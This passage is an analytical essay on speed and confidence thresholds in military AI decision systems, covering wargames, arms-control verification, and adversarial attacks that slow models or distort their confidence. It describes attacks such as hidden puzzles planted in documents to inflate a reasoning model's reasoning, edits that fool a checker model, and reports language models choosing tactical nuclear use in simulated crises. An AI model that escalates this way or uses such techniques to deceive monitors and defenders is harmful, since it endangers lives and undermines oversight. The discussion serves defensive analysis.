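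The United States and Japan had kept people in charge of decisions and exposed mostly machines to danger. RAND considered this arrangement less escalatory, but it let China take the initiative. Advocates of speed would emphasise the lost initiative, and advocates of caution the dead crew. This was one exploratory game with no slower version for comparison, so it can't show how much speed contributed to either result.

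*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. The researchers randomly told teams that a new AI weapon had high or low accuracy and that its crew had much or little training. Neither accuracy nor training made a detectable difference to the teams' choices, but with only about 12 teams in each combination, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, it counts against the assumption behind confidence-gated speed that commanders will delegate more to a system with better evidence behind it.

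The script for the second half of the game had the president use the weapon regardless of the team's advice. The weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Keating played the Chinese side in a similar game at the same institution, with a system that had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required human approval before firing, but the script had the system open fire on an American ship anyway. Such games can show how people delegate and react to an accident, but not how likely the accident is or whether human approval would have prevented it.

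Other researchers have had language models play the leaders. King's College London reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of its games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and were surprised when the AI players at first avoided war. These games test the models' judgement, which varies with the scenario, and provide little evidence about the effect of faster weapons.

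### Slowing only some actions

A middle position is to slow only the actions that others will see or that nobody can undo. RSIS proposes asking, before acting on a machine's warning, whether the response is visible, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments, and whether it narrows later options. By this test, a staff could alert its own officers or request another satellite picture at machine speed, but would wait for a person to decide before moving a fleet or intercepting a ship. The Cipher Brief article, which mostly argues for speed, also recommends separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions.

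This fits how thresholds are calculated, since an action that does little harm when wrong needs less confidence. It would have caught the report about the Chinese ship, no matter how confident the model sounded. It also limits the bottleneck that Hill and Gerras worry about, because most of a headquarters' decisions are internal.

Sorting the actions is hard. RSIS notes that an opponent may interpret extra surveillance as target selection, so a reversible step by one side can still alarm the other. In RAND's game, sinking a cargo ship with nobody aboard helped bring about the battle that killed people, though it may have seemed a minor step. Firing an interceptor at a missile is irreversible but can't be delayed. The rule works best for attacks on fixed sites and for moves in a crisis before fighting starts.

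### Pressure to lower the threshold

A military's staff will have reasons to loosen whatever rule it adopts. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded operators to lower the threshold for automatic action without getting permission. In the earlier example, suppose the least certain 5% of cases hold 40% of the errors. If staff review only those cases, they halve their workload, but wrong actions among the fast cases rise from 1.2 to 1.8 per half hour. They will notice the shorter queue at once but may not notice the extra errors for weeks. A system could guard against this by requiring a senior commander's approval for each change to the threshold and recording who made it.

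Competition between countries adds to the pressure to decide quickly, and a small calculation shows when it outweighs the risk of accidental war. Suppose a country gains 3 units if it is faster than its rival and loses 3 if it is slower. Suppose also that each country that lowers its threshold adds a risk of accidental war, and that this added risk lowers each country's payoff by r units.

If r is 2, each country gains 1 by lowering its threshold, whatever the other does. If both lower their thresholds, neither is faster, and each is 4 units worse off than if both had kept them. If r is 4, a country loses 1 by lowering its threshold, even if its rival has already done so. Countries need an agreement to keep their thresholds in the first case, but each should keep its own without one in the second. The disagreement over speed is largely about which case is real, and nobody has measured either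 quantity.

Leaders may also overestimate the benefit of speed and underestimate the risk of accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a period early in a technology's life when people think it works better than it does, and a government in that period would make both errors. The article also gives reasons to expect restraint. Militaries want weapons that work, leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and countries that are sure their nuclear forces would survive a first strike have less reason to automate. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons.

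According to Keating, the Pentagon also put pressure on the AI company Anthropic in 2026 by threatening to bar it from government work, reportedly because the company insisted that nobody use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

### Whether rivals could verify restraint

An agreement on thresholds would be hard to check. The Sasakawa article notes that autonomous systems are often software based on civilian technology, which makes them much harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. An inspector could confirm that a missile battery requires 97.5% confidence before firing, but an officer could change the setting after the inspector left.

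Rivals can catch some cheating by watching exercises, but they can't confirm restraint. If a battery fires two seconds after detecting a target, observers can be fairly sure that no person considered the case. If it fires after 30 seconds, a person may have decided, or the software may simply have waited. Physical limits, such as a switch that a crew member has to hold down or a small number of loaded launchers, are easier to inspect, but a country could remove these in a crisis too.

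Countries may even want to advertise a low threshold. Players in RAND's game set their weapons to more autonomous modes to signal resolve. Keating describes a similar idea from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with weapons that would fire on any Soviet ship that crossed it. Soviet leaders might have stayed away if they had believed the threat, but it would have worked only by removing the pause in which either side could reconsider.

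Countries could make more modest agreements without inspecting software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about autonomous systems they deploy. This might help a government explain a malfunction before the other side retaliated, but it would not verify anyone's threshold.

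A country can also act alone. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports on a game about a future South China Sea crisis in which the United States and China deployed large uncrewed forces. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused or cheated. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who organised the game, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway, and that one predictable side makes accidents less likely. His reasoning is persuasive for avoiding collisions, where caution has little downside, but weaker for holding fire under attack, where the cautious side could lose its ships.

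## How an opponent can exploit a system that slows down

If a system slows down when its confidence is low, an opponent gains by lowering that confidence. The opponent might try to delay the system until its time budget runs out, or to flood its operators with deferred cases. Both tactics exploit the confidence gate itself. An opponent might also try to make the system confident in a wrong answer. This works against any automatic weapon, and it also gets past a confidence gate because confident answers receive the least review.

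### Decoys, jamming and false identities

Militaries pursued these aims long before they had AI. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped millions of aluminium strips, code-named Window, that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Radar operators could not pick out the bombers, and Britain lost only 12 of 791 aircraft. Germany recovered over the following months by relying on evidence the strips did not affect. Fighter pilots looked for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights, and a new airborne radar used a different wavelength.

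Flooding defenses with decoys is common in the war in Ukraine, where Russia mixes cheap unarmed drones with armed ones. Defenders use up a shot or lose time on each decoy they can't dismiss.

Operation Bolo, in January 1967, is the classic case of false confidence. American F-4 fighters flew the routes of F-105 bombers over North Vietnam, used the bombers' call signs and carried their jamming pods. North Vietnamese controllers sent MiG-21s to intercept what they took for bombers, and the US Air Force credited its pilots with shooting down seven. The Americans had copied every sign the controllers relied on, so the signs were all consistent.

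Transponder signals are also easy to fake when they carry no secret code. In June 2021, false signals in the system ships use to broadcast their positions showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa.

An opponent can also trick a defender that acts fast. In June 1982 Israel flew drones that appeared as attacking aircraft on Syrian radars in Lebanon's Bekaa valley. The Syrian crews would have done better to wait, but they switched on their radars and fired, which revealed their positions, and Israel destroyed most of the batteries that day.

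### Slowing the computation

An attacker can also slow the software. Early-exit networks stop computing once an intermediate answer is confident enough. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) altered images slightly so that no intermediate answer became confident. They scored each network from 0, when no image finishes early, to nearly 1, when almost all finish very early. The attack cut one network's score from 0.77 to 0.01. The network's accuracy also collapsed, but a variant of the attack designed to preserve accuracy left 81% of answers correct while holding the score to 0.02, so someone checking only the answers might notice little.

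That attacker knew everything about the network. When Hong and colleagues prepared the images on a different type of network, the score fell only to 0.63. Training on attacked images helped somewhat, keeping the score under attack between 0.32 and 0.44, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to about 72%.

The attack can at most remove the time that early exits save, because it can't make a network run past its last layer. On a system split between a small device and a remote server, the average delay rose from 0.5 to 11 milliseconds for one set of images and from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds for a harder set. Increases this small would not matter to a ship with 41 seconds to respond.

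Trackers are more exposed because their workload grows with the number of objects they follow. *SlowPerception* (2024) attacked the cameras of self-driving cars and made the software follow about 2,700 objects instead of 26. The average delay was 8.3 seconds, which would be a fifth of the ship's 41 seconds.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested newer detectors that take the same time whatever the picture contains. The attack instead slowed the tracker that processes the detectors' output. Changes to the picture too small to see made the whole process 9% to 47% slower with one common tracker, which still met every deadline. With changes four times as large, two other trackers became more than 13 times slower and missed the deadline on every frame.

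An opponent can slow a reasoning model in a different way, by making it write a longer chain of reasoning. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated puzzles in documents that a model consulted to answer a question. The model worked through the puzzles, then usually answered the question as well as before. In the worst case, OpenAI's o1 used 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of 160. At 100 tokens a second, that would take 74 seconds instead of less than two.

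Newer models are not more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from early 2025, though part of the increase may come from longer reasoning in general. Three filters designed to catch malicious prompts flagged none of the attacks. Using another model to remove irrelevant text stopped the extra reasoning when the puzzle was woven into the document, but roughly halved accuracy. A headquarters that feeds web pages or captured documents to a language model has this weakness, while a ship's missile defence probably does not.

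### Lowering confidence to fill the queue

An opponent can flood operators without sending any extra objects if it can lower the system's confidence in the ones it already detects. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images so that a classifier gave the same answers with less confidence. On traffic signs, average confidence fell from 98% to 59%. In the earlier example, where a ship may fire above 97.5% confidence, a similar drop would send nearly every hostile track to a person.

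Lowering confidence was also easier than raising it. For images at about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 trial queries to one network to lower confidence by ten points, and 36.5 to raise it towards 100%. For another network, it needed 20 and 884. Even with the two networks averaged, the attack cut their joint confidence from 92% to 64%. One detection method that caught ordinary attacks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, scored only 0.71 against this one.

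Small changes to a prompt can also lower the confidence that a language model states. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered it by up to 30% on average, and most defences they tried did not help or made things worse. The models' answers often changed as well. The models were mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5.

A few extra doubtful cases can overwhelm a small team. In the earlier example of an air-defence centre with two operators, if an opponent added 20 decoys an hour that the system was unsure about, the mean wait would rise from 58 seconds to 147. With 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds, the queue would grow without limit.

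*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the approach of deferring fewer cases when reviewers are busy. An enemy could flood such a system with cases, then send the real attack while the machine is deciding more of them alone. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes a subtler attack that steers a case to a reviewer the attacker chooses, possibly the one least able to judge it.

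### Creating false confidence

Deceiving a system can also make it faster. When Hong and colleagues used ordinary attacks, which aim only to cause wrong answers, one network's accuracy fell to 10%, but its early-exit score rose from 0.77 to 0.85 because it was confident in its wrong answers and stopped sooner.

An attack can also raise a system's confidence in a wrong answer without changing the answer. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) introduced this kind of attack for image classifiers, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tried it on four models that answer questions about pictures, and discarded any altered picture that changed even one token of the answer.

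They then tested a confidence gate whose threshold let through 10% of wrong answers on normal pictures. Under attack, the gate accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. In one test, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%, far below the 50% that accepting every answer would have given.

The attacker in that test knew which answers were right. An attacker without that knowledge could still make two of the confidence measures rank wrong answers above right ones more than half the time.

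These results apply to an attacker who has a copy of the model and can tailor edits to each picture. The altered pictures did not work on other models, and ordinary image compression removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the attack's effect on the score. An enemy usually can't edit the pixels in a ship's camera and has to change what is in front of the camera instead. The danger is greater for a military that uses a publicly available model or loses a drone with its software intact.

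### Deadlines with a fixed fallback

A deadline limits how long an attacker can delay a decision. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of slowdown attacks, that a system does not necessarily fail when its model slows down. The outcome depends on how much spare time the system has and what it does with a late result. They suggest capping the work that enters each slow stage, such as the number of detections passed to a tracker.

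A cap on detections also discards real objects. In *TrackFlood*, the cap largely restored the tracker's speed but dropped a significant number of real detections. Suppose a tracker accepts at most 50 detections and receives 5 real ones and 100 phantoms that look equally convincing. Each real object then has a 48% chance of being accepted.

An enemy that knows the fallback can exploit it. If the ship holds fire when time runs out, an attacker only has to keep the evidence inconclusive for 41 seconds. If the ship fires instead, the attacker can use decoys to empty its launchers, or create doubt about an airliner so that the ship shoots it down. Varying the fallback by class of target reduces both risks, but an enemy will try to make its missiles resemble a class on which the ship holds fire.

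### Thresholds hidden from the enemy

Keeping the thresholds secret makes it harder to design a decoy that stays just below the threshold for dismissal or just above the one for firing. Secrecy does little against an attack that lowers confidence from 98% to 59%, because 59% is below any sensible threshold for firing.

An enemy can also learn a system's confidence threshold by probing it. If the defender reacts visibly and consistently, each probe can halve the range of possible values, so seven probes would locate the threshold to within one percentage point. The enemy would need to know how confident the system was about each probe, which is hard without a copy of the system. A defender can make probing less useful by not reacting to every probe, or by using different settings in peacetime.

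Hiding the model seems to protect more than hiding the threshold, though this protection ends if the enemy captures the equipment. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had a second, independently trained model check the first one's answers. The checker's AUROC averaged 0.66 on normal pictures and 0.57 when the attacker had access only to the first model. It fell to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, when the attacker could query the checker's scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker had the checker's full details.

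Keeping the system's criteria for hostile behaviour secret also has drawbacks. Friendly and civilian pilots won't know which behaviour to avoid, and a rival government can't verify the system's restraint.

### Sensors that are hard to fool together

Using sensors that work on different principles is the best protection against false confidence. A webcam showed a ship's real location when its broadcast position was faked, and pilots could still see bombers that aluminium strips had hidden from radar. Operation Bolo worked because the Americans could imitate every sign the controllers checked before the fighters came within sight.

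But requiring sensors to agree makes it easier for an enemy to delay the system. Suppose the enemy has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently of the others.

| Rule for acting | Enemy must fool | Chance of a false answer | Chance of blocking a true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides | That sensor | 30% | 30% |
| Two of three agree | Any two | 22% | 22% |
| All three agree | All three to deceive, any one to block | 3% | 66% |

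Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false answers, but lets the enemy stall the system two-thirds of the time. Requiring only two to agree is a compromise that improves both figures slightly. The unanimous rule suits a strike on a building but not a defence against missiles.

A jammer that affects two radars on similar frequencies, or a decoy that gives off both heat and a radar echo, removes much of the benefit.

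### Uncertainty as evidence of attack

A system could also treat a sudden rise in uncertainty as a warning, because jamming often accompanies an attack. A crew that sees ten clear tracks become uncertain at the same time should be suspicious.

A low-confidence warning misses attacks that make the system falsely confident. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether a classifier's confidence could reveal which images an attacker had altered. Under the strongest attack, confidence had an AUROC of 0.02, meaning that altered images almost always had higher confidence than normal ones. It worked much better to check whether the classifier's answer stayed the same after a slight change to the image, which gave an AUROC of 0.73, but the paper does not claim that this check would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

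The greater danger is that the warning could speed up a decision that should slow down. The earlier track is 91% likely to be hostile, which is odds of 9.6 to 1. If jamming is five times more likely when a track is hostile, the warning raises those odds to 48 to 1, or 98%, which is above the 97.5% threshold. The system would then fire, although it has no new information about the track itself and its sensors are working worse than before.

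The mistake is to count the jamming as evidence of hostility without discounting the radar evidence it has weakened. If jamming cuts the strength of that evidence from 950 to 1 to 100 to 1, the probability is only 83%, even with the fivefold increase. If a fault in the ship's own equipment weakens the evidence by the same amount, there should be no fivefold increase, and the probability is about 50%. Aboard *Gettysburg*, a rule that treated confusion as a sign of attack would have strengthened the crew's false belief that the returning jets were missiles. An enemy, or a third country that wanted a war, could exploit such a rule by jamming a warship as an airliner approached.

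A safer design keeps "we may be under attack" separate from "this track is hostile". A rise in uncertainty could alert the crew, activate another sensor and prepare decoys, but it should not lower the threshold for firing. The ship would still respond more slowly to a real attack under jamming, and its commanders would have to make up the lost time with earlier detection or accept the added risk.
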